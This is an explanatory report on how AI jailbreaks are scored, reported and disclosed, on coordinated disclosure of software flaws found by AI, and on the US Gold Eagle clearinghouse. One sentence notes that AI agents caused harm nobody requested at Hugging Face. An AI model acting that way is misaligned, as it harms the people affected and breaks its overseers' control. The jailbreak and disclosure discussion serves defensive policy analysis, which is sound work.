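V is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak works on, and M is the share of tested models it works on. R is the share of forbidden subjects it works for, and F is how complete the forbidden output is. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score of 6.95 to an example jailbreak that works on three of five companies' models, seven of ten models overall and two of three subjects, with 80% complete output.

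The framework now covers subjects well beyond hacking. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) lists illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. 0DIN also provides software for calculating the scores, which leaves less room for judgement than the newer scales do.

JEF, however, does not measure capability gain. A jailbreak might work perfectly on every subject but only on one model, the most dangerous in the world. With the same five companies and ten models, V would be 0.2, M would be 0.1, and R and F would both be 1, giving a score of 6.65, slightly lower than 0DIN's example. JEF therefore ranks a complete failure of the strongest model's safeguards below a less consistent jailbreak that works on many models, including weak ones. It also gives full marks for forbidden output that anyone could find in a library. Anthropic and the forum were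 right to put capability gain first, even though it is the hardest factor to measure.

None of the three scales has an axis for what a model is connected to. According to Kumari, Microsoft says that people should judge an incident's severity by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the technique alone. A jailbroken chatbot can only produce text, but if the same model has access to a company's customer records and can send emails, the same jailbreak could do immediate harm. CVSS lets an organisation adjust a flaw's score to its own circumstances, and the jailbreak scales could add something similar.

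The scales also don't apply when a model causes harm that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July, because there is no jailbreak technique to grade.

### Has any government agreed to use a scale?

No government is publicly known to have agreed to base its actions on either CJS or the forum's framework. Anthropic says "the government" gave it feedback on CJS, though this doesn't commit officials to anything. The company wants developers and governments to be able to discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms.

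The US government has tied action to severity scores before. In 2019 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal agencies to fix flaws with critical CVSS ratings in their internet-facing systems within 15 days, and those with high ratings within 30. In 2021 it added a list of flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, with deadlines that did not depend on CVSS scores.

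A comparable rule for jailbreaks might require a developer to restrict a model within a day of a critical finding, and bar officials from seeking its withdrawal over a low-severity one. Anthropic would have welcomed the second requirement in June. But officials would have had to accept a score of zero for capability gain based on Anthropic's tests, or run their own before acting. The forum's framework could also become part of the minimum standards that companies promised under the September White House accord, because they are coordinating that work through the forum. Nobody is known to have proposed this, and the standards are due less than six weeks after comments on the framework close.

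## How are jailbreaks reported, and who is told first?

In 2026, a researcher who found a jailbreak had no single place to report it. Where to report it, and how freely the researcher could discuss it afterwards, depended on whose model it worked on and what kind of harm it allowed.

The most open arrangement is a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which Anthropic announced on 30 June, the day the export controls ended. It runs on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports from outside security researchers. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, but anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. People who report a jailbreak can publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other developers whose models have the same weakness.

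Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests safeguards for developers including OpenAI. They know the system well, but they stand to gain if developers treat outside testers better.

### From report to repair

Anthropic said on 30 June that it was creating a round-the-clock team to monitor its main submission channels for jailbreak reports. It grades each reported cyber jailbreak itself, presumably on its five-level draft scale. For the most severe class, it promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

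Its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. The example doesn't quite fit the scale, because none of the four axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak. A jailbreak could presumably reach the top level before any attack, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would then respond as fast. The promise also sets no limit on how long confirmation can take, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published response times for the lower levels.

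Someone who loses patience and posts a jailbreak online raises its severity grade, because Anthropic's scale takes discoverability into account. The higher grade is accurate, since posting the technique makes it more dangerous, but it also means that a jailbreak reported discreetly may look less urgent.

Anthropic promises to notify "appropriate government counterparts" quickly once it has investigated a "significant" jailbreak. It has not defined "significant", set a deadline or named the agency it would notify. It rated Amazon's jailbreak minor, so on a strict reading it would not have had to tell the government about the one jailbreak that took its best public model offline for 19 days. After the events of June, it would probably report a similar case anyway.

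### Terms at other developers

Anthropic's terms are much stricter for biological threats. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), researchers apply to join, sign an NDA and try to get a model to answer a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic grades the answers against an internal rubric and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Participants may say they took part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed.

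OpenAI runs a similar scheme. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all five test questions. OpenAI has since moved the scheme to GPT-5.6 and still requires an NDA.

OpenAI also has a general Safety Bug Bounty. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams sort the submissions between them. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily found information. It considers other flaws case by case if they give a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The last condition suits software bugs better than jailbreaks. OpenAI could refuse to pay for a jailbreak because it has no quick fix, even though that is a reason to rate it as more severe on Anthropic's scale.

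The table compares Anthropic's cyber programme with the terms at three other developers. The terms listed for Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) follow Barton-Cooper and Gleave's description from August.

| Developer | Scope | Payment | Secrecy | Legal protection | Time to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | No NDA; finder and Anthropic agree when to publish | Unclear for jailbreaks | Monitoring around the clock, but no known deadline |
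| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | $25,000 top prize in the GPT-5.5 round | NDA on all prompts, answers, findings and communications | Unclear for jailbreaks | No known deadline |
| Google | Jailbreaks excluded from its vulnerability programme; users can flag a bad answer | None | No jailbreak programme, so no NDA | Unclear for jailbreaks | No acknowledgement |
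| SpaceXAI | Jailbreaks excluded from its bounty; finders can email its safety address | None | No jailbreak programme, so no NDA | Unclear for jailbreaks | Only an automated reply in one reported case |

People who report ordinary software flaws get better terms than people who report jailbreaks. In its general bug bounty, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. It also offers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action over research it considers to have been in good faith. But the programme excludes jailbreaks, and trying to get harmful answers out of a model breaks developers' usage rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore argue that researchers can't be sure a safe harbour protects them. Even a clear safe harbour would bind only the company, not prosecutors.

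OpenAI also offers more for critical security flaws than for jailbreaks. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 in November. That is about seven times the prize for jailbreaking GPT-5.5.

### What outside researchers complain about

Outside reports matter because even well-defended models can be jailbroken. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI's search in July had found none for that model.

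Their first complaint is that reporting channels are hard to find or barely work. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, attaching screenshots that included redacted evidence of chemical weapon instructions. He received only an automated reply. The two also tried Google's in-product tools, which let users mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it.

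Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to an open form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats, so the claim that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons goes too far. Anthropic doesn't promise on that page to reply, pay or allow publication, which makes the form a fairly poor channel. Anthropic's bigger problem may be having too many routes. Its general bug bounty and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) give different email addresses for jailbreaks, in addition to the form and the two HackerOne programmes.

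Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that Anthropic's secrecy rules depend on the type of harm. They think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does, because Anthropic opened its cyber programme only after the government had shut Fable 5 down. The timing supports them, but there is also a good reason to treat biology differently, because instructions for a dangerous pathogen remain dangerous after the developer closes the jailbreak that produced them.

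That reason explains why the prompts and answers are kept secret, but not why a researcher may never say that a jailbreak existed or how long the developer took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication could cause serious harm. They would let developers keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or an agreed period has passed. This seems about right, and developers would lose little except some control over their reputations.

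Strict terms also drive some people away. Katie Moussouris, who gave Anthropic her opinion of Amazon's report, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, people who find jailbreaks might sell them on the black market, but its own cyber programme pays nothing.

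Other researchers announce their jailbreaks to the public first. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of the model's core protections. There was no neutral body that outsiders could ask to settle the dispute.

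### Sharing between companies

The third complaint is that results aren't shared beyond the first company to receive them. A researcher who has signed an NDA with one developer can't easily tell whether it allows her to warn a second one about the same jailbreak.

Companies can warn each other directly. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example, and its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary. The forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, but outsiders can't tell how many or how quickly.

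The forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's June testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). SpaceXAI was not a member, so it was outside the arrangement. It was the company that most needed the information, since its Grok 4.5 was the easiest to break of the four models FAR.AI tested in July.

### Why the rules for software bugs don't fit

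The software industry mostly follows coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center has received reports, coordinated fixes with the affected companies and helped time the announcements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something similar for jailbreaks, but three differences between jailbreaks and software flaws make this harder.

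A jailbreak may never have a complete patch. Anthropic says its new classifier doesn't block Amazon's technique every time. Whether that counts as fixed is debatable, and a finder who has agreed to wait for a fix could wait indefinitely. Google argues that repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programmes are therefore the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both sides may be right, since a developer can often block a reported technique quickly without ever patching the flaw completely. Setting a publication date in advance would avoid the argument over what counts as fixed.

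Jailbreaks of hosted models are in one way easier to deal with than flaws in ordinary software, because the developer can change the safeguards on its own servers and protect everyone at once. Users of ordinary software have to install a patch, and attackers can target those who haven't.

A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. Suppose OpenAI blocks one within a week and Google needs three months. Publishing after a week would give attackers a technique that still works on Google's model, but waiting would let the slowest company decide when the public finds out. For software flaws that affect several AI services, Anthropic asks finders to report separately to each company, which works only if every company reads the reports it receives.

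Publishing a jailbreak is riskier than publishing a software flaw. An attacker who reads about a software flaw often still has to write an exploit, whereas a jailbreak may be only text, which anyone who reads it in full can use the same day. This is the best argument for withholding the exact wording for longer than the software industry would.

### Should an investor or competitor go to the government?

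Amazon reportedly warned Anthropic before it warned officials. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells Fable 5, so it stood to lose money if the model became unavailable, which makes its warning more believable. It also develops competing AI models and could benefit from Anthropic's trouble, but there is no public evidence that it acted for that reason.

A finder with these interests should still be free to warn the government, because the developer has an interest in grading the flaw as minor and shouldn't have a veto over who hears about it. Anthropic's rules for ordinary software flaws come close to such a veto. Anthropic asks finders to tell no third party until it confirms in writing, and the rules state no exception for governments. If those rules had applied to Amazon's jailbreak, Amazon would have needed Anthropic's permission to call the White House. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every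 NDA to allow reports to government bodies.

The trouble in June had more to do with how the warning reached officials. When a chief executive phones a cabinet member, officials hear an alarming conclusion they have no means to check, and the developer can't answer a report it hasn't seen.

The 2026 drafts would not have helped much. Anthropic's scale is for grading jailbreaks, and its promise to notify officials binds only Anthropic, not Amazon or other finders. The Frontier Model Forum's framework is also a grading system, which Kumari describes as a way to rank risks and decide what to fix first. Neither Kumari's account nor Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports any rule on whom a finder must tell, or when. No draft is known to require finders to declare their financial interests, or officials to show the developer what they have received.

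A workable rule could require the finder to send the same written report to the developer and to CAISI, and to declare any investment, contract or competing product. Both would get the report at once if the jailbreak could cause severe harm. For anything milder, the developer would get a fixed period to respond first. CAISI would try to reproduce the result before any official acted on it. Under this rule, Amazon could still have raised the alarm, but Lutnick would have had a test result before he signed the order. The rule's main weakness is that officials might not be able to wait for a test in an emergency, which is what they believed they faced in June.

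Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would grade each report and notify the government and all affected developers at the same time, under a limited embargo. Nobody would have to choose whom to tell first. But developers would have to agree to take part, and they would pay for the bounties, which could make the organisation reluctant to offend them. In July, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities made a small start by releasing FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. It also depends on developers choosing to respond.

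## What rules govern software flaws that AI systems find?

No general US law requires someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's software to report it, or to keep quiet while the maker writes a fix. Disclosure instead depends on company policies and custom. Anthropic and Google tightened their policies in November 2026 because AI models were finding flaws faster than people could fix them. The European Union has had a binding reporting rule since September, but it covers only flaws that attackers are already using.

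### The usual steps

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software. The maintainer reproduces it, judges how serious it is and writes a fix. Companies that build products on the same code may get early notice under an embargo, so they can all release updates together. The maintainer then publishes the patch, usually with a short advisory and a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. Full technical details come some weeks later, after users have had time to update.

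Finders set deadlines because a company could otherwise ignore a report for years. The best-known deadline comes from Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. It gave vendors 90 days to release a fix. If a vendor did so, the team published the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it published them on day 90. It allowed only seven days for flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

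Embargoes depend on trust and often fail. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw called php2shell that leaked in October, a day before its embargo was due to end. According to the internet security company Akamai, a researcher then published a reconstruction of the flaw before a patch existed, and attacks started before most administrators knew their systems were vulnerable.

### One flaw in Linux

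In 2026 Xinyang Ge, who works at Anthropic, reported a flaw in the networking code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The flaw, CVE-2026-98432, had been there since Linux 4.4, released in January 2016. An attacker could trigger it over a network without logging in, and its CVSS severity score was 9.8 out of 10. Anthropic says Claude wrote a working demonstration that took full control of some servers.

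Kernel developers fixed the flaw in mid-October by changing four lines of code. But most organisations get Linux from a distributor such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which has to add the fix to its own version and send it out. Hackaday reported on 6 November that both distributors still listed their systems as vulnerable on 31 October. Red Hat had published firewall rules that customers could use in the meantime.

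Project Zero's Willis (2025) calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". During the gap, anyone can read the fix and work out what it repairs, but users can't install it yet. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the relevant type of connection, and he saw other people scanning the internet, apparently for vulnerable ones. Nobody had reported mass attacks by 6 November.

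### How many flaws get fixed?

Project Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic told CNA that the true impact was probably at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check either number, and Anthropic has not published how many of these flaws the partners fixed. Until May, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. They had asked for this secrecy, partly because they feared becoming targets, according to Quartz (2026).

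Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are better documented publicly. The table combines the company's 22 May report with its dashboard, including the May version quoted in a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Independently reviewed | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
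| Confirmed as real | 1,587 of those | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, which is still low. Security writer Bruce Schneier found the May figures suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details.

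Anthropic gave three reasons in May why so few flaws had known patches: the 90-day deadlines had barely started, it was probably missing some patches that maintainers released without an advisory, and maintainers had too much work. The first reason no longer explains much, because by 2 November every flaw reported by 22 May was more than 160 days old. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 early reports, 967 of them, or about 60%, would still have no known patch. Some were probably false alarms or bugs maintainers saw no need to fix, but overwork probably explains many of the rest.

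Findings also wait in a queue before Anthropic reports them. Six outside security firms check the findings for Anthropic, and by November they had reviewed about one in six and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received only 1,862 reports through this route. Somebody else had already reported some of the other confirmed flaws. Anthropic says many others are real but still waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

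The other 3,225 reports, almost two thirds of the total, went to maintainers without the outside check, and Anthropic warns that they may include false positives. In May, Anthropic said it sent reports without this check when maintainers asked. Its dashboard now describes such requests as only one of the circumstances in which it does so.

### The view from the maintainers

Anthropic says that several open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have asked it to send flaw reports more slowly. They were already dealing with a large number of poor AI-written reports from other people. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, who described a "seemingly unending deluge" in April from researchers using language models to search for flaws. He added that maintainers on his projects were also using such models to write the fixes.

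False reports waste maintainers' time because somebody has to investigate each one. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program used in a huge number of products. He found that only one of five vulnerabilities identified by Mythos deserved a CVE number, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). That is far below the 94% that Anthropic's outside firms confirmed. However, five findings are a very small sample, and Stenberg applied a stricter test than the firms, which count a bug as valid if it is real, even if its maintainer would never treat it as a security problem.

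Organisations that search their own code have fared better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic says that business customers used the weaker Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These organisations have paid staff who know the code and can decide how much to scan, while volunteers can't control how many reports they receive.

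Better models may reduce false alarms. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from nonsense. But the real flaws still have to be fixed. Chainguard, the Linux Foundation, and IBM with Red Hat have each started projects to coordinate this work. These could help, although a maintainer may now have to deal with several coordinators.

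### Why deadlines are getting shorter

The 90-day deadline assumed that a flaw would probably stay secret while the software's maker worked on a fix. That is less likely when many people run similar models on the same code. In October OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel and produced 948 working exploits for about $1.2 million, all of which required the attacker to already have some access to the machine. Others were clearly searching the kernel too. During the ten-day scan, other contributors patched more than 100 flaws of the same type, though these may not have been the same flaws OpenAI found.

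Attackers also need less time once a patch is out, because AI tools can help them work back from the patch to the flaw within hours. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that 45% of the IT service providers surveyed by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems. There are also far more flaws to patch. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 vulnerabilities in October and nearly 1,000 in September, when the usual monthly number had been about a tenth of the September figure. Microsoft credits AI for the increase, according to Hackaday. Attackers were known to be using only one of the October flaws, so an administrator can't sensibly treat them all as equally urgent.

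On 16 November, Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines, and Google's Project Zero changed its rules at about the same time. The policy OpenAI adopted in 2025 left deadlines open by default.

| Policy | Usual deadline | When full details appear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, flaws reported before 2027 | 90 days | About 45 days after a patch |
| Anthropic, flaws reported from 1 January 2027 | 30 days if critical or high, 45 days otherwise | Usually 30 days after a patch |
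| Google Project Zero, before the change | 90 days | 30 days after a patch |
| Google Project Zero, after the change | 90 days, then 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 | At the deadline, patched or not |
| OpenAI | No fixed default | No fixed default |

Project Zero sets the same deadline for every flaw because it thinks severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. This view is reasonable, but attackers can do more harm with a serious flaw once they find it, which supports Anthropic's shorter deadline for those. Google's new rule also rewards speed, since a vendor that releases a patch on day 10 gives its users 80 days to install it before the details appear, while one that waits until day 88 gives them two days.

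Anthropic has the most detailed rules on flaws found by AI. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher will generally confirm each finding before Anthropic reports it. Anthropic will state in its reports when AI found the flaw, suggest a fix where it can, and agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large number of reports. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the finding to an outside coordinator. The policy does not cover findings that no human has reviewed, so it may not apply to some of the reports that now go straight to maintainers. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also covers flaws that AI finds in open-source and commercial software.

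While a flaw is still secret, Project Zero publishes the names of the vendor and the product, the date of its report and the deadline. Anthropic instead publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters calculated from the text of its report. Nobody can recover the report from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the text has not changed. Anthropic's ledger of these hashes had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

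The main objection to shorter deadlines is that volunteer maintainers can't work three times as fast to meet them. Hutchins told ITPro (*Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*) that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". By May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said that month that its serious findings took two weeks on average to patch, well under 30 days, but this average probably reflects the flaws that were quickest to fix.

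In practice Anthropic has been lenient. About three weeks after the dashboard launched, the security company VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past the 90-day limit. In November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that were overdue. If it strictly enforced the new deadlines at the current patch rate, it would publish details of hundreds of unpatched flaws. The shorter deadline makes good sense for Microsoft or Apple, but for a project with two volunteers, the suggested fix and the agreed pace will probably matter more than the deadline.

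### The clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the executive order of 2 June required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with help from the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to keep participants from scanning the same software twice, confirm that reported flaws are real, and coordinate the patches. The White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle (White House, 2026).

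The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with contributions from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Reports arrive through VINCE, a system run by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which also operates the CERT Coordination Center. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that an official told reporters the project would use closed models, including Mythos, to find flaws. Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) reports that the White House would not name the companies taking part. Anthropic had promised on 30 June to join.

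Participation and reporting are voluntary, and Gold Eagle does not order companies to fix flaws, according to SC Media. The White House said at the launch that it had already begun collecting and ranking vulnerabilities. It is not known to have since published a count of them or an example of a patch that resulted from Gold Eagle.

The government has not published its ranking method either. The institute says that VINCE will use automation and AI to decide which reports go to the CERT Coordination Center's analysts first. According to the White House, engineers from industry and government then set priorities and work on fixes. Officials know which industries foreign hackers are trying to enter, and they could take that into account, which CVSS does not. A moderate flaw in a program used by water companies might then deserve attention before a critical flaw in a photo editor.

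Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who defended Fable 5 in June, thinks the private sector was coping well and that the government should rebuild CISA instead. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security is more hopeful. She told Cybersecurity Dive that checking reports and removing duplicates before they reach maintainers would be valuable, but that the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts for a programme of this size. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. Both are probably right to doubt that Gold Eagle can coordinate most scanning, since researchers outside it will carry on as before.

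Companies also have legal reasons for caution. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* notes that Congress had authorised the main legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats only until 30 September 2026. American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub* reports that the Treasury had promised banks that their security scan results would stay private and away from regulators. Banks have a further worry because that promise is hard to reconcile with a project meant to share findings across government.

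### Could the government keep a flaw for itself?

Intelligence agencies use unpatched flaws to break into foreign computers, so they have a reason to want some flaws kept secret. The NSA reportedly used one in Windows for more than five years. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Within weeks, the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, but many organisations had not installed it.

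US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. Under a charter that the White House published in 2017, an agency that learns of a previously unknown flaw sends it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosure or secrecy. Other agencies, including the Treasury, Homeland Security, Commerce and the CIA, then have about five working days to object. If they can't agree, a board of their representatives votes. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying or police work against how widely people use the software and how much harm an attack could do. It also considers the likely effect on American companies and foreign relations. If the government keeps a flaw secret, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

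Outsiders see little of this process. In its first public figures, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, including ten it had earlier decided to keep secret. It did not say how many it was still keeping secret.

The process mainly concerns flaws that agencies find or buy. It generally doesn't cover flaws that researchers report to the government to get them fixed quickly, so a flaw sent to Gold Eagle should go straight to the software's maker. But the executive order involves the NSA in the clearinghouse, and no known published rule stops an intelligence agency from using a flaw it sees there before the patch is ready. Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* lists how long findings will stay among the participants as an open question. There is no evidence that any agency has misused a report.

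AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. If the NSA can find a flaw with a commercial model, a Chinese agency with a similar model may find it too, and American companies would stay exposed while the NSA kept it secret. Using a flaw even briefly would leave the software's users at risk, though agencies might argue that flaws are now so easy to find that they can replace one when somebody patches it. A company that finds a flaw can protect itself and others by telling the software's maker no later than it tells Gold Eagle, so that the maker can start on a patch whatever the government decides.

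### The European reporting duty

The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026. It applies to manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU, including American companies. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA. Serious failures can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

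The reporting duty applies only once somebody is exploiting a flaw, so most of the flaws that AI models find do not trigger it. It would have covered one of the more than 1,400 flaws that Microsoft fixed in October. The duty also falls on the manufacturer rather than the finder. If Claude found a flaw in a German company's router, this rule would not require Anthropic to report it. The German company would have to report it only once it knew that somebody was exploiting it. Volunteers who give their code away for no commercial purpose are mostly exempt, but a company that sells a product containing their code is not.

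The 24-hour deadline often means reporting a flaw before it has a patch. In 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts warned that this would give governments a stock of unpatched flaws that intelligence agencies could misuse or hackers could steal. Under the final law, the national team that receives a report can delay passing it to other countries if sharing it would create a security risk.

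## What does a US access order mean for users and governments abroad?

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the night of Friday 12 June, it was about 3 am on Saturday in London and 11 am in Tokyo. Foreign customers got no more warning than American ones. Both groups regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer than the Americans on Lutnick's list.

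### What foreign users lost

Most businesses probably lost little at first. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026), an article on a Dutch technology site, pointed out that the models were only days old, so no European company was likely to have built its whole business around them. Anthropic's older models also kept working. An order against a model that companies had used for a year would do far more damage.

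Contracts give customers little protection when a US order cuts off access to a model. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) advised lawyers to look again at clauses on suspension, export control and force majeure. A force majeure clause excuses a company from its obligations when something outside its control, such as a government order, stops it from meeting them. If a German manufacturer builds its customer service around an American model and the model is suddenly withdrawn, the supplier may owe the manufacturer nothing, while the manufacturer still owes its own customers a working service. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) told companies to consider what they needed to do to keep operating.

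Foreign defenders had more at stake. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, on a visit that ended on 13 May, promised Japan's government and banks access to Mythos within two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*. On 22 May Japan's financial regulator urged banks to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, if necessary by suspending their own systems. Anthropic granted the access on 2 June. Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* quotes Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama as "very grateful".

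Lutnick signed the export order ten days later. The order did not fix the flaws in the banks' own software, and an attacker could still look for them with another model. It named Mythos 5, not the Preview that Japan had received, and it is unclear whether the banks could keep using the Preview. They had a substitute in OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Japan's major banks had also received, according to Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*. India had less to lose, since The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reports that Anthropic was still discussing the Preview with a handful of Indian organisations when the order came.

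### What governments said and did

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded on Sunday 14 June that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk, according to a report dated 15 June (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). Politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined calls for "AI sovereignty" (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*).

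The EU's actions mostly began before the order. In early June, the Commission had proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to stop foreign states from deciding whether Europe gets strategically important AI. It had also been negotiating for access to Mythos since the spring, and continued to do so after the order. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the EU agency ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, after five months of talks.

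Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was gentler about Washington. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said on 14 June, but Canada would be wrong not to diversify (Los Angeles Times, *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*, 2026). He added that information still flowed well between the two governments and that American officials had told Canada of their concerns about the models (Erkul Dayanc, *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance*, 2026).

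Canada's national AI strategy supports the Toronto company Cohere and open-weight models. Cohere's co-founder Aidan Gomez called the order "a massive wake-up call" in a Bloomberg interview carried by the Los Angeles Times, though his company sells an alternative to Anthropic's models.

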